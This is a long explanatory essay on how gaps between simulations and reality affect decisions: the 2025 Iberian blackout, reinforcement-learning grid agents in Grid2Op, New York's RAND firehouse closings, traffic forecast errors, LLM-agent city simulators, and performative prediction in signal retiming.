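At the time, Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Just after 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. If they had been absorbing 20 units of reactive power for every 100 megawatts they produced, they would then have absorbed 100 units less, which raises the voltage. Plants that controlled the voltage would have absorbed more as the voltage rose.

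At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Plants near Badajoz took another 727 megawatts off the grid at 12:33:16, and plants in several provinces took off 928 more over the next two seconds. Each loss removed some absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage and tripped more plants. Emergency schemes disconnected customers as designed, but they were meant for a shortage of generation and falling frequency. Disconnecting customers unloads lines, which can make an overvoltage worse.

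The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid. A twin that accurately tracked only inertia and frequency would therefore have missed the main danger.

A model could also have been wrong about when plants disconnect. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main grid, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some disconnected at lower voltages than the rules permitted, or without the required delay. A simulation that used the settings in the rules would have kept those plants running. Operators also couldn't monitor most small rooftop systems, and data from two manufacturers show that many of these disconnected as the voltage rose.

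Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argued that it had scheduled enough plants and that some failed to provide the voltage control the rules require. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, points out that fewer voltage-controlling plants were scheduled for the day of the incident than for any earlier day of 2025. One plant had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it. The panel's findings support part of each account. Some conventional plants did not meet the requirements. But the operator also relied on people to switch its shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, and about 42% of the reactors' capacity was unconnected at 12:32.

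EPRI adds that day-ahead simulations are only as good as their models and need timely updates. Among other things, the panel recommends that operators verify plants' protection settings, share dynamic models, and save a common snapshot of the grid model right after a major event.

Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, propose a simulation that includes the protection relays. For each possible event, it calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay and checks whether the relay would trip before the voltage controls respond. On four benchmark grids and a 2,000-node system that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to a further trip within the relays' time window. This is a strong result for a simulated grid, but in Spain the method would also have needed the relays' real settings, which often differed from the required ones.

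### Training agents on a simulated grid

Engineers can't train a reinforcement learning agent on a real grid, because its early mistakes would cut off customers' power. The French transmission operator RTE therefore developed an open-source simulator, Grid2Op, as *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains. Grid2Op became the basis for Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions held from 2019 to 2023.

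An agent in Grid2Op acts every five minutes. It can change the output of power plants, which is expensive, or rearrange the connections inside a substation, which costs almost nothing. Each simulated substation has two busbars, the conductors that join lines, generators and customers. Moving a line from one busbar to the other changes the routes that power takes. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) count 55 possible arrangements for a substation with four lines, two generators and one load, and more than 65,000 for some larger ones.

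After each action, the simulator solves the steady-state equations. By default, it disconnects a line that stays overloaded for more than three steps, or immediately if the load exceeds 150% of the limit, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The run ends when customers lose power.

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports on the 2020 competition, which tested agents on 24 simulated weeks. An agent scored 0 for lasting as long as one that did nothing and 80 for completing the week, with up to 20 more for reducing costs. In one track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines. The best agent, from the Chinese company Baidu, averaged 59, and on nine of the weeks, no agent lasted to the end. In the other track, the mix of power plants varied. Baidu won again with 51, but a simple program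 that tried 200 fixed actions in the simulator came second with 49, so learning added little in that track.

One team's score fell ten points between the practice scenarios and the final test because the team had tuned its agent too closely to the practice set. This is a small example of the optimizer's curse, and it happened even though both sets came from the same simulator.

Results improved slowly at first, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) reported that even the best agents failed more than 30% of L2RPN test scenarios. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, almost solved the smallest competition grid, which has 14 substations. Their agent searches through possible sequences of actions, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. On average, it kept the grid running for 98.4% of a 28-day run, compared with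 91.8% for the strongest agent without such a search and 10.5% for doing nothing. These percentages are slightly high because they average the peak results of four training runs. The grid also had no opponent, and real transmission networks have thousands of nodes.

### What Grid2Op leaves out

Grid2Op moves from one steady state to the next in five-minute steps. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) distinguishes switching between steady states from switching during the seconds after a disturbance, and Grid2Op represents only the first kind. The swings in 1996 lasted 75 seconds, and the final voltage rise in Spain in 2025 took about as long. Either collapse would fit inside a single step, so an agent's training in Grid2Op includes nothing like them.

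In the agents that the survey covers, designers also add a hand-written rule that keeps the learned part inactive until some line reaches a threshold, on average 93% of its limit. Zetto and colleagues' basic version waits until 98%. The rule speeds up training, but it depends on an accurate limit. If the real limit is 5% below the simulated one, a line at 98% of the simulated limit is already at 103% of the real one.

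The same agents learned fastest and most steadily when they observed only the line loads. Adding voltages and other measurements slowed learning. Observing only line loads makes sense in Grid2Op, where overloaded lines cause most of the problems. In Spain, however, many lines carried too little power and the voltage was too high. An agent with these inputs and this threshold could have treated the grid as safe and done nothing. Grid2Op calculates voltages, but Marchesini and colleagues don't list overvoltage relays among its operating constraints.

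All ten leading agents in each track of the 2020 competition tested actions in the simulator before choosing one. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) notes that this test is imperfect because it uses forecasts of demand and generation. But Grid2Op uses the same power equations to test an action and to calculate its actual result, which hides another part of the gap between the model and a real grid. In a real control room, an error in those equations would affect the test but not the grid.

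The simulator can also make an agent too cautious. According to *HUGO* (2024), a run may end because the simulator finds no solution to its equations, which sometimes happens when the grid is far from its original arrangement. The agent can't tell this from a blackout, so it may learn to avoid arrangements that would work on the real grid.

Switching has drawbacks that training may not account for. Han and colleagues treat the move from one arrangement to another as a separate problem, which matters more when operators switch often. Marchesini and colleagues add that engineers disagree about how often equipment can switch without wearing out.

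### AI in control rooms in 2026

None of these studies reports a learned agent controlling a real transmission grid or advising its operators. Zetto and colleagues ran their August 2026 tests entirely in simulation. Marchesini and colleagues, some of whom work for the grid operators RTE (France), National Grid ESO (Britain) and 50Hertz (Germany), write that more realistic simulators are a necessary next step before deployment. They say operators still rearrange substations by hand, based on what has worked before.

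Grid operators may have tested agents privately, so the published studies can't rule out that one is already in use in some control room. The studies agree that the likely first use is an assistant that recommends actions to an operator. The organizers of L2RPN envisage this, and *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) stresses that operators must be able to audit such recommendations.

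Control rooms already use automated simulation. EPRI describes tools that check the grid against possible failures every five or ten minutes, and warns that rapid switching can change the grid faster than these tools can check it. On the morning of the blackout, Spanish operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected the voltage. An agent that recommended actions faster could worsen this problem unless the tools ran a new check before each action.

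An operator's approval is a weak safeguard if the operator checks the recommendation with the same model the agent trained on. In 1996, an engineer who tested the flows to California in the standard model would have seen the swings die out and approved the flows. Recordings of how the grid responded to past disturbances are a more independent check.

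## What happens when city planners rely on a simulated city?

City planners seldom have anything like the recordings of past disturbances that grid engineers can check a model against. They build a bridge or close a fire station once, the effects take years to appear, and nobody can observe the city that would have existed without the decision.

City planners get little feedback on decisions such as closing a fire company, a crew that runs one engine or ladder truck. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) covers 115,000 structural fires in New York between 1968 and 1970, about 100 a year for each of the city's roughly 375 companies. Suppose five fires a year in one company's area become serious, and closing the company raises that to six. Because the number varies by chance, the city would need 44 years of records before the closing and 44 after it for the difference to reach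 two standard errors. Pooling records from many closings would shorten the wait, but by then many neighbourhoods would have lost their companies.

Planning mistakes are also hard to reverse. A city that wants to reopen a fire station has to find another crew and building, and reopening it won't restore the homes that burned down while it was closed.

### New York's fire models

In 1968 New York began a partnership with the RAND Corporation, a research organization known for military studies. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) gives the modellers' account of the partnership. Kolesar had worked on the fire project. Fire alarms had risen from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968 with almost no extra firefighters, and some fire companies answered more than 8,000 a year.

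*A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) describes a program for comparing rules about where to station fire companies, when to move them and how many to send to an alarm. The team built the simulation first because testing new policies on real fires would have been expensive or dangerous.

The advice on closings came mainly from a simpler formula, which the team had tested in the simulation. It estimates the average distance a company travels to an alarm:

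D = k √(A / (N − U))

A is the area of the region, N the number of companies there, U the average number that are busy, and k a constant. Closing one company lengthens the average trip by only 6% if nine are free, because √(9/8) is about 1.06, but by 15% if four are free. A travel-speed model then converts distance into time.

In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), the critics Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who obtained RAND's reports in 1973, explain how the results led to closings. They write that the analysts sorted neighbourhoods into seven hazard classes and equalized the calculated response times within each class. A neighbourhood whose times were shorter than its class average could lose a fire company. From 1975, a second program, the firehouse-siting model, calculated travel times after each possible closing and picked the company whose loss would lengthen them least.

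*Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* reports that the city disbanded six companies and permanently moved seven in November 1972. The city also began sending fewer companies to alarms that seemed less serious. Wallace and Wallace say the formula was the only basis for choosing the companies in 1972, while RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) describes it as a partial basis for recent changes. More closings followed during the city's budget crisis, and by 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies. The firefighters' union and the affected neighbourhoods sued and lost, which Green and Kolesar attribute partly to the strength of the analysis.

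### Response time in place of fire loss

The formula predicts how soon a fire company arrives, not the deaths, injuries and burned homes that matter to residents. Faster arrival surely helps at any given fire, but a minute saved matters more in some places than in others. Wallace and Wallace point out that the calculated time ends at the alarm box, and that getting water on the fire can take another two to ten minutes, usually longer in a crowded tenement than in a one-family house.

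The choice of objective can matter more than the accuracy of the formula. Suppose two districts in the same hazard class each cover four square miles, and they share ten fire companies that are always available. One district has 900 alarms a month and the other has 100. To minimize the average distance companies travel over all alarms, the city should put eight companies in the busier district and two in the quieter one. To equalize the two districts' average distances, it should put five in each, which makes the average trip over all alarms 15% longer.

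New York had placed its fire companies most densely where large fires were most frequent. Those areas therefore had short calculated response times, and under a rule that equalized times they would appear to have companies to spare. This would happen even if the formula were right, so the problem is an omission from the reward rather than a fault in the simulator. The choice between a low citywide average and equal times is political. A later model by Kenneth Rider, another member of the team, made that choice explicit with a setting officials could adjust.

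The analysts knew that response time was a stand-in. Wallace and Wallace describe a memo from 1972 or 1973 in which Edward Ignall asked what a minute of response time was worth. He proposed relating property damage to distance in the fire records for 1968 and 1969, then checking the result against records from the next two years. He also listed obstacles, such as fires that burn for a long time before anyone reports them. RAND's study of damage and distance came out in 1977, more than four years after the first closings.

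### Model errors and political choices

Some of the critics' objections concern the model's accuracy. To measure travel speeds, the team timed about 2,000 trips by 15 vehicles. Eleven of the vehicles were in Lower Manhattan, none were in the Bronx, and none were engines. The sample was poor, but this may not have made the model much less accurate. The measured speeds varied little with region or time of day, and Green and Kolesar report that analysts in other cities later confirmed the travel-time model.

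Using averages is a more serious problem. Suppose a district has eight free companies during half of its peak hours and two during the other half. The average is five, so the formula predicts that closing one will lengthen trips by 12%. If the closing leaves seven free companies in the calmer hours and one in the worst, the average trip becomes 30% longer. The example is extreme, and the team had found that averages usually gave a good approximation. But the approximation was most likely to be poor in the busiest districts, where companies ran from one fire to the next.

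RAND's police model had a similar weakness, which the police discovered because they could compare its predicted delays with real ones. The model assumed that each call needed one patrol car, although more than 30% of New York's calls needed several. A rough adjustment worked while cars were plentiful. In the late 1970s, the city cut its patrol force to a smaller one that the model had helped to plan. Real delays were then much longer than the model predicted, and the department commissioned a better model.

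Other decisions were political. The mayor's office asked for the cuts, and the analysts used the models only to help choose where to make them. The analysts had also found that the city kept the same number of fire companies on duty around the clock, although alarms peaked in the evening. They proposed several ways to match crews to alarms, which might have made some of the closings unnecessary. The firefighters' union defeated all of these proposals before the search for the least harmful closings began.

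Wallace and Wallace go further and argue that the models gave cover to "planned shrinkage", a policy of withdrawing services from poor neighbourhoods so that people would leave. Roger Starr, the city's housing commissioner, openly proposed this in 1976. The Wallaces add that the city often reopened fire companies in white or integrated middle-class areas. Those reopenings are evidence of unequal political influence. The original closings are weaker evidence of intent, because a rule that equalized response times would have taken companies from densely served poor districts regardless of what officials wanted.

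### What caused the fires?

People still disagree about whether the closings caused the fires that destroyed much of the South Bronx in the 1970s. Wallace and Wallace argue that the closings set off an epidemic of fires and abandoned buildings that spread from block to block. The journalist Joe Flood also blames the attempt to streamline the fire department, according to *Why the Bronx Burned in the 1970s* (2017), a forum post about his account.

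The cuts may have made the fires much worse, but they can't have started the rise, because alarms had nearly doubled by 1968, four years before the first closings. Wallace and Wallace themselves date the start of the contagion to 1968.

Insurance is another possible cause. *The Bronx Is Burning*, a 2025 working paper, studies insurance plans that 26 states set up in the 1960s for neighbourhoods that private insurers avoided. In declining areas, a payout could exceed the building's market value. The paper compares neighbourhoods by whether they were likely to have access to the plans, before and after the plans began, in both participating and non-participating states. It finds that the plans led to significant disinvestment in housing. This is good evidence about neglected buildings but less direct evidence about arson, and a 1978 government inquiry reached no firm conclusion on whether the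 plans had caused arson. *The Bronx Still Burns*, published in *Dissent*, reviews a history by Bench Ansfield, who links the arson to the growing power of finance, insurance and real estate. Wallace and Wallace respond to arson theories in general by arguing that proven arson was never more than a small share of building fires.

These causes could have acted together, because a fire that a landlord sets also spreads further if the fire company arrives late. To isolate the effect of the closings, researchers would have to compare fire losses in districts that lost companies with losses in similar districts that kept theirs.

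### How accurate are traffic forecasts?

Road forecasts are easier to check, because a counter can measure the traffic once the road opens. *The changing accuracy of traffic forecasts* (Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues, 2022) compares forecasts with measured traffic for 1,291 road projects in the United States and Europe. Traffic was 6% below the forecast on average. The average error in either direction was 17%, or 8,500 cars a day on a road forecast to carry 50,000. The recession explains much of the shortfall. After an adjustment for high unemployment between 2008 and 2014, traffic was about 1% above the forecasts.

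An earlier study by the Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues (2005) covered 210 road and rail projects in 14 countries. Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, and a quarter by more than 40%. The road errors went in both directions, and traffic was on average somewhat higher than forecast. Rail forecasts were much worse, with nine out of ten too high. The average overestimate was 106%, so only about half the expected passengers used the lines.

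Flyvbjerg attributes the repeated optimism about costs and benefits to deliberate misrepresentation by project promoters, arguing that honest mistakes would scatter more evenly around zero. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, answer that honest forecasts would show the same bias among the projects that get built, because overly favourable forecasts help projects win funding. Their explanation is an example of the optimizer's curse, since the government is choosing projects based on forecasts that contain errors.

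They tested the size of the effect on 461 road and rail projects considered for Sweden's 2010 to 2021 investment plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects with the highest apparent benefit-cost ratios. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects had average cost overruns and benefit overestimates of about 15%. With a standard deviation of 50%, both rose to about 30%. Average cost overruns in 21 published studies ranged from 0 to 50%, so selection could explain many of them without any dishonesty.

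Selection is a less convincing explanation for the rail forecasts. An overestimate of 106% is more than three times what the Swedish simulation produced with very noisy forecasts, so selection alone could explain it only if errors were even larger or competition for funding were much fiercer. Neither inflated forecasts nor selection for high forecasts explains the average for the older roads, because both should leave roads with less traffic than forecast. Building the roads may have created some of the extra traffic.

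Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest a test of the selection theory. If forecasts differ from the truth by random amounts, the built projects with the lowest true value should have the largest overestimates, since they needed the most luck to be chosen. But deception could produce the same pattern, because promoters of weak projects have the most reason to exaggerate. Showing intent requires other evidence, such as documents that show someone changing a forecast to win approval. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is substantial evidence of deception, and claim to have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion.

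In their simulation, the average disappointment grew when a government required a higher ratio of benefit to cost, because projects then needed more luck to qualify. But as with the 200 signal plans, the chosen projects were still far better than a random selection.

### Douglass Lee's criticism of large urban models

In 1973 the American planning scholar Douglass Lee rejected large urban models, programs that tried to represent a whole city's housing, land use and travel together. He objected that they attempted too much at once, needed more data than cities had, and were too coarse to help with actual decisions. He concluded that they had achieved none of their goals, and that for each purpose there was either a cheaper way to get the information or a more useful question to ask.

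Modellers replied to Lee in a 1994 journal symposium. One of them, Michael Wegener, described about a dozen urban models then in operation, so the field had survived. Cheaper computers and better data had also weakened Lee's objection about cost. But the field's survival is weak evidence that its models were accurate, because an agency may keep using a model to meet regulations that require a forecast.

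New York's experience partly supports Lee. Green and Kolesar report that the firehouse-siting model was the simplest the team built and the most influential and enduring. An early simulation of ambulances in one Brooklyn hospital district was useful for a similar reason. It addressed one question, where ambulances should wait, and showed that they should wait near the patients rather than at the hospital. The city still stations ambulances on the street. Neither model represented a whole city, but the fire team trusted its simple formulas only because it could test them in a detailed simulation.

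### Cities populated by language-model agents

Recent simulators are designed to be more detailed than the models Lee criticised. Each resident is a language-model agent with a written description, such as a retired teacher without a car, and the program prompts a language model to plan that person's day. Planners can describe a new policy in ordinary words instead of writing a new behavioural rule.

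Many of these systems have had little testing against real cities. *GTA* (Lämmer, Colley and Ebel, 2026) classifies most earlier ones as not validated on real data. These include *GATSim* (2025), whose agents remember past trips and adjust their plans on a test network. Other researchers check the agents against another model, which misses any error that both models share. *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025) compares simulated commuters with the standard theory of the morning rush hour. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) has agents representing communities vote on 27 combinations of transit fare, sales tax and driver fee, and compares the results with a conventional travel model.

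Santos, Viana and Silva (2026), in *When Plausible Is Not Realistic*, compared two simulators, AgentSociety and their own reconstruction of CitySim (which is not public), with movement data from Greater Paris and Shanghai. Each run had about 500 agents. For Shanghai, they also compared two separate samples of 500 real residents with each other to find out how much mismatch chance alone would produce.

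| Shanghai | AgentSociety | CitySim | Second sample of real residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in trip length (km) | 8.7 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Error in time spent at each place (hours) | 4.8 | 36.4 | 0.3 |
| Overlap of the trip tables, largest zones | 14% | 5% | 30% |

The first two rows show how far, on average, the simulated values would have to shift to match the real distribution. They leave little doubt that the simulated travel is unrealistic. The overlap figures are harder to interpret, because even two groups of real people overlapped by only 30%.

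In Paris, AgentSociety reproduced the reasons for people's visits fairly well, but simulated activity in many areas peaked three to twelve hours too early or too late. A planner might find a few agents' diaries quite believable and still misjudge when rush hour happens.

Some of the faults did not come from the language model. AgentSociety could send a hungry agent to any place on the map, whether or not it served food. More than half of the 223,149 places on the Paris map were benches, bicycle racks, bins, post boxes and similar objects. The tests used a fairly small language model. A stronger one might plan more realistic days, but it would still need a better list of places.

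*CityBehavEx* (Santos, Viana and Silva, 2026) leaves most movement to established mobility models and uses small trained models to determine which activities suit each person. The system simulates 75 days of activity for 100,000 people in under an hour on one graphics card, and the paper reports a better match with real movement patterns.

### From past behaviour to new policies

GTA, which simulates Berlin, has had one of the more thorough checks. Lämmer and colleagues compared 35,769 agents with a 2017 German travel survey. The typical error in the shares of walking, cycling, driving and public transport was about four percentage points. The simulated shares were closer to Berlin's real ones than those of any other German state except Hamburg. Trip lengths were much less accurate. Their error was about three times the average difference between Berlin and another state. Trips under half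 a kilometre made up 2.9% of simulated trips and 12% of real ones. The agents also cycled too much and rarely went out at night, which Lämmer and colleagues call "role model behavior".

The match for travel modes is fragile. When the researchers replaced the language model with another of similar size, the error rose from 4 to 12 points, and removing the worked reasoning from the prompts raised it almost as much. They also drew the agents' characteristics from the 2017 survey and selected the rule for choosing destinations because it best matched real trip lengths. The comparison is therefore closer to calibration than to validation on new data.

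As with traffic counts, even a perfect match with the 2017 survey would be limited evidence about a new policy. About a quarter of trips in Berlin are by public transport. One model could reproduce that share by assuming people ride because parking is expensive, and another by assuming they ride because they own no car. If the city doubled parking fees, many drivers would switch to public transport in the first model but few would in the second, and planners couldn't tell from the survey's totals which model was right.

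*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) recommends a better test: comparing such models with observed responses to policy changes that nobody used to adjust the models. For example, Germany sold a monthly ticket for local public transport at €9 in the summer of 2022, and researchers could ask GTA's agents how they would have reacted.

A language model complicates that test because its training data may include the result. The model in GTA dates from 2024, so its training data probably included reports on how people used the ticket. Its agents could reproduce the right answer from that data and still be wrong about the next fare change. A fairer test would use a policy that began after the model's training data ended, and would record the forecast before anyone counted the passengers. Until a system passes such tests, it is better suited to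 suggesting ideas for further study, the use Lämmer and colleagues recommend.

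## How does the gap change after deployment?

A forecast that was accurate when a city adopted a plan can become wrong later. New buildings go up, sensors fail and people change their habits for reasons unrelated to the optimizer. People also respond to the optimizer, for example by switching to a road where it has improved the signals. If engineers then retrain the twin, the new data come from a city the optimizer has been controlling, so they contain little information about what other plans would do.

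### How fast signal plans age

Fixed signal timings have the longest record of this kind of change. They go out of date by about 3% a year on average, according to the UK Department for Transport's leaflet *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999). The usual source for this figure is a 1986 conference paper on ageing signal plans by M. C. Bell and R. D. Bretherton, which the leaflet lists.

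The leaflet's other numbers fit that rate. SCOOT, a system that keeps adjusting signals in small steps, was estimated to cut delay by 12% compared with up-to-date fixed plans and by 20% compared with typical ones. If up-to-date plans cause 100 hours of delay, SCOOT causes 88 and typical plans cause 110. At 3% a year, delay takes a little over three years to grow from 100 hours to 110, and that is a realistic age for a signal plan. The agreement is weak confirmation because someone may have calculated the 20% from the ageing rate. Bretherton also helped to develop SCOOT.

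Later studies found large differences between places. The US highway agency FHWA's *Frequency of Signal Retiming* summarizes a study of North Carolina junctions, where the benefit of retiming varied widely and showed no relationship to how fast traffic had changed. That study recommended retiming every 24 to 30 months. *The Timing to Retime and Maintain Traffic Signal Systems*, which simulated three main roads, found instead that traffic per lane and its growth rate were useful for estimating the loss. Simulated growth may be more orderly than real growth, which can also change where drivers turn.

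*Investigation of Traffic Signal Timing Optimization Schedules* (Park and Agbolosu-Amison) compared five retiming intervals, from two weeks to one year, for 11 signals in Virginia. One year was best, but it was the longest interval tested, so the best interval may be longer. *Assessing Longitudinal Arterial Performance and Traffic Signal Retiming Outcomes* (Lavrenz, Day and colleagues, 2015) followed a road in Indiana whose traffic grew by about 36% in five years. Engineers adjusted the coordination between its signals in 2010, 2013 and 2015, and each time the costs of travel time and unreliability fell by about 5% on average. If those gains made up for ageing, the plans had lost roughly 2% a year. A loss of 2 or 3% a year is a reasonable average, but it doesn't reliably predict the loss at any one junction.

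An outdated plan also makes its replacement look better. At one traffic level in the simulations of *Timing Sensitivity in Actuated Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a controller that responds to traffic beat a fixed plan with a 40-second setting by 18%. It would have beaten the 60-second plan by 72% and the 90-second plan by 88%.

Signal equipment also ages after deployment. Warwick's *The effect of minor traffic signal faults on congestion and emissions* compared days with and without a faulty detector at a junction in England, and journeys on every approach took longer with the fault. ITS UK, an industry body campaigning for investment in upgrades, rates 51% of England's signal equipment as past its intended life and expects that share to reach 61% within two years, according to Highways Magazine. Old equipment isn't necessarily faulty, though.

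Learned controllers may lose performance faster than conventional ones as traffic changes. In *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, Taschin and Tonguz (2025) prepared controllers for 20 traffic patterns at one simulated junction, then ran each controller on all 20. Every pattern had 4,000 vehicles an hour, and only their turns and arrival times differed. Travel times rose as the new pattern differed more from the one the controller was prepared for, and Taschin and Tonguz report that performance declined more sharply for the learned controllers. But each learned controller had trained on a single pattern, which few cities would do.

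### Electricity forecasts during the 2020 lockdowns

The lockdowns of March 2020 changed electricity demand within days, and the models that forecast it had no comparable event in their data. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) measured the effect on a standard model. Its average error was 1.39% in the months before the lockdown, 4.83% in the first month and 3.12% over the next seven weeks. The model used real temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so errors in the weather forecast can't explain the increase.

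Versions that kept adjusting to new data did better. The best single one had errors of 2.73% and 1.62% in the two lockdown periods. This required marking the start of the lockdown as a break, which let the model change quickly. Without this, the same method had an error of 3.66% in the first month.

Another version of the model applied the change in demand already seen in Italy, where the lockdown had begun a week earlier. On the first two days its typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the standard model. But Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand, and in the later period this version's error reached 6.09%, about twice the standard model's.

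Adapting quickly is risky when the change is temporary. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) tested a model that followed the drop in demand in France and Germany. The forecasts it made in spring 2020 were too low for much of the following year.

The pandemic's effect on forecast accuracy varied from place to place. In northern Italy, the grid operator's average error was about four times its normal size, according to *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* (2021). *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared day-ahead forecasts in seven American markets and found a much smaller effect. The average error in May 2020 was 3.1%, up from 2.4% a year earlier, and by July it was slightly below the 2019 level. California's May error rose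 from 2.7% to 6.0%, while New York's error was lower than in 2019 in every month from March to July.

*Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) reports that California's load forecasts were too high by 5.39% on randomly selected days in April 2020, compared with 1.28% in 2019. Ruan and colleagues report a smaller rise in error for the whole of April, from 2.8% to 3.9%, so the selected days probably exaggerate the increase.

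Grid operators could compare each day's forecast with the real demand and correct the next forecast by hand, which city planners can rarely do.

### When drivers respond to better signals

A signal plan can itself change the traffic, whereas the lockdowns would have happened whatever the forecasts were. Suppose 2,000 drivers an hour choose between two roads. The trip takes 10 + x/100 minutes on the main road, where x is the number of cars using it, and 15 + y/200 minutes on the back road, where y is the number of cars there. Drivers choose the faster road until both trips take equally long, which happens with 1,000 cars on each. The city then retimes the signals, which cuts 2.5 minutes from the main road trip and adds 0.5 minutes to the back road trip.

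| | Main road | Back road | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 cars, 20 minutes | 1,000 cars, 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Forecast with the old traffic | 1,000 cars, 17.5 minutes | 1,000 cars, 20.5 minutes | 19 minutes |
| After drivers switch | 1,200 cars, 19.5 minutes | 800 cars, 19.5 minutes | 19.5 minutes |

Half of the predicted gain disappears because each driver who switches slows the main road more than they speed up the back road. Switching can also make the result better than the forecast. If the city had instead cut 2.5 minutes from the back road and added 0.5 to the main road, the forecast would again have been 19 minutes, but switching would have lowered the average to 18.5.

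Repeated retiming can make the situation much worse. In an example from the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025), an engineer divides 60 seconds of green between two roads that carry 35 cars a minute in total, and keeps adjusting the split so that both are equally close to capacity. We can infer from these numbers that one road clears 30 cars per minute of green and the other 60. The slower-clearing road is slightly closer to capacity, so it gets more green. This attracts more drivers, so the road gets even more green at the next retiming.

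Green time on that road clears fewer cars, so each retiming lowers the total capacity, from 36 cars a minute towards 35, which equals the demand. Trips take 2.1 minutes at the start, 5.1 after ten retimings and 856 after fifty, though real drivers would give up long before that. Each retiming still looks sensible for the traffic the engineer has just measured.

Faster roads can also attract trips that people would not otherwise have made by car, which planners call induced traffic. *Forecasting the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Energy Use* (2019) estimates an elasticity of about −0.39, meaning that a 10% fall in the cost of driving, including time, raises the distance people drive by about 3.9%. If time were the only cost in the two-road example, this elasticity would add 17 drivers and reduce the saving from 0.50 to 0.44 minutes. Some earlier estimates were up to five times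 as large, which would reduce the saving to 0.30 minutes. According to the paper, few estimates exist for the cost of time alone, and researchers don't agree on its effect. Induced trips also benefit the people who make them, so they aren't purely a loss.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The economist Robert Lucas made a general version of this argument in 1976. A relationship estimated under one policy partly reflects how people have adapted to that policy, so it may not hold under another. For example, many commuters may leave home at seven because a bridge jams at eight. A model that treats departure times as fixed will overestimate the benefit of better signals at the bridge, because some commuters will then leave later and the jam will return. The usual remedy is to model why people leave when they do, including how much they dislike waiting compared with getting up early.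 But there is little evidence about those reasons while everyone faces the same jam.

Computer scientists study a related problem called performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it is supposed to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) starts from work by economists in the 1950s. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a forecast of the fastest route, which becomes wrong when so many drivers follow it that the route fills up.

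Retraining on data collected after deployment sometimes closes the gap. Suppose an app predicts that a road will take p minutes, and drivers avoid the road when p is high, so the trip actually takes 30 − p/2 minutes. A prediction of 10 leads to an actual time of 25. Using each actual time as the next prediction then gives 17.5 and 21.25, and the predicted and actual times converge on 20. If drivers react three times as strongly and the actual time is 50 − 1.5p, a prediction of 18 leads to 23, then 15.5, then 26.75, so retraining makes the errors grow.

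Even when retraining settles down, the result can be poor. Let F(x) be the traffic that develops once people have adjusted to a signal plan x, and J(x, F) the plan's score in traffic F. A plan x_S is performatively stable if no other plan scores better in the traffic that x_S produces. A performatively optimal plan x* accounts for the traffic that each alternative would produce:

Stable: J(x_S, F(x_S)) ≥ J(x, F(x_S)) for every plan x

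Optimal: J(x*, F(x*)) ≥ J(x, F(x)) for every plan x

The engineer in the textbook is moving toward a plan that causes infinite delays, even though the engineer's own rule would call for no further adjustment to it. A city could make the same mistake if it stops retraining once the plan no longer changes.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence them, but also shows that these predictions are often undesirable. If a twin predicts no cyclists on a road, the city may build no cycle lane, and then nobody will cycle there, as predicted.

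*A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested retiming methods on 28 signals in a 60-day simulation of downtown Denver. The simulated drivers changed routes during the day, and bad trips made them less likely to drive on later days. The paper's own method improves the timings slightly each day for the current demand, then measures how demand responds. It aims for a stable plan, because finding an optimal one would require knowing how demand responds to each change.

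This method did best overall. On the last day, 27 of the 28 junctions had one of the two best grades for delay. Fully optimizing every 15 days did worse than optimizing once at the start, in both traffic performance and stability.

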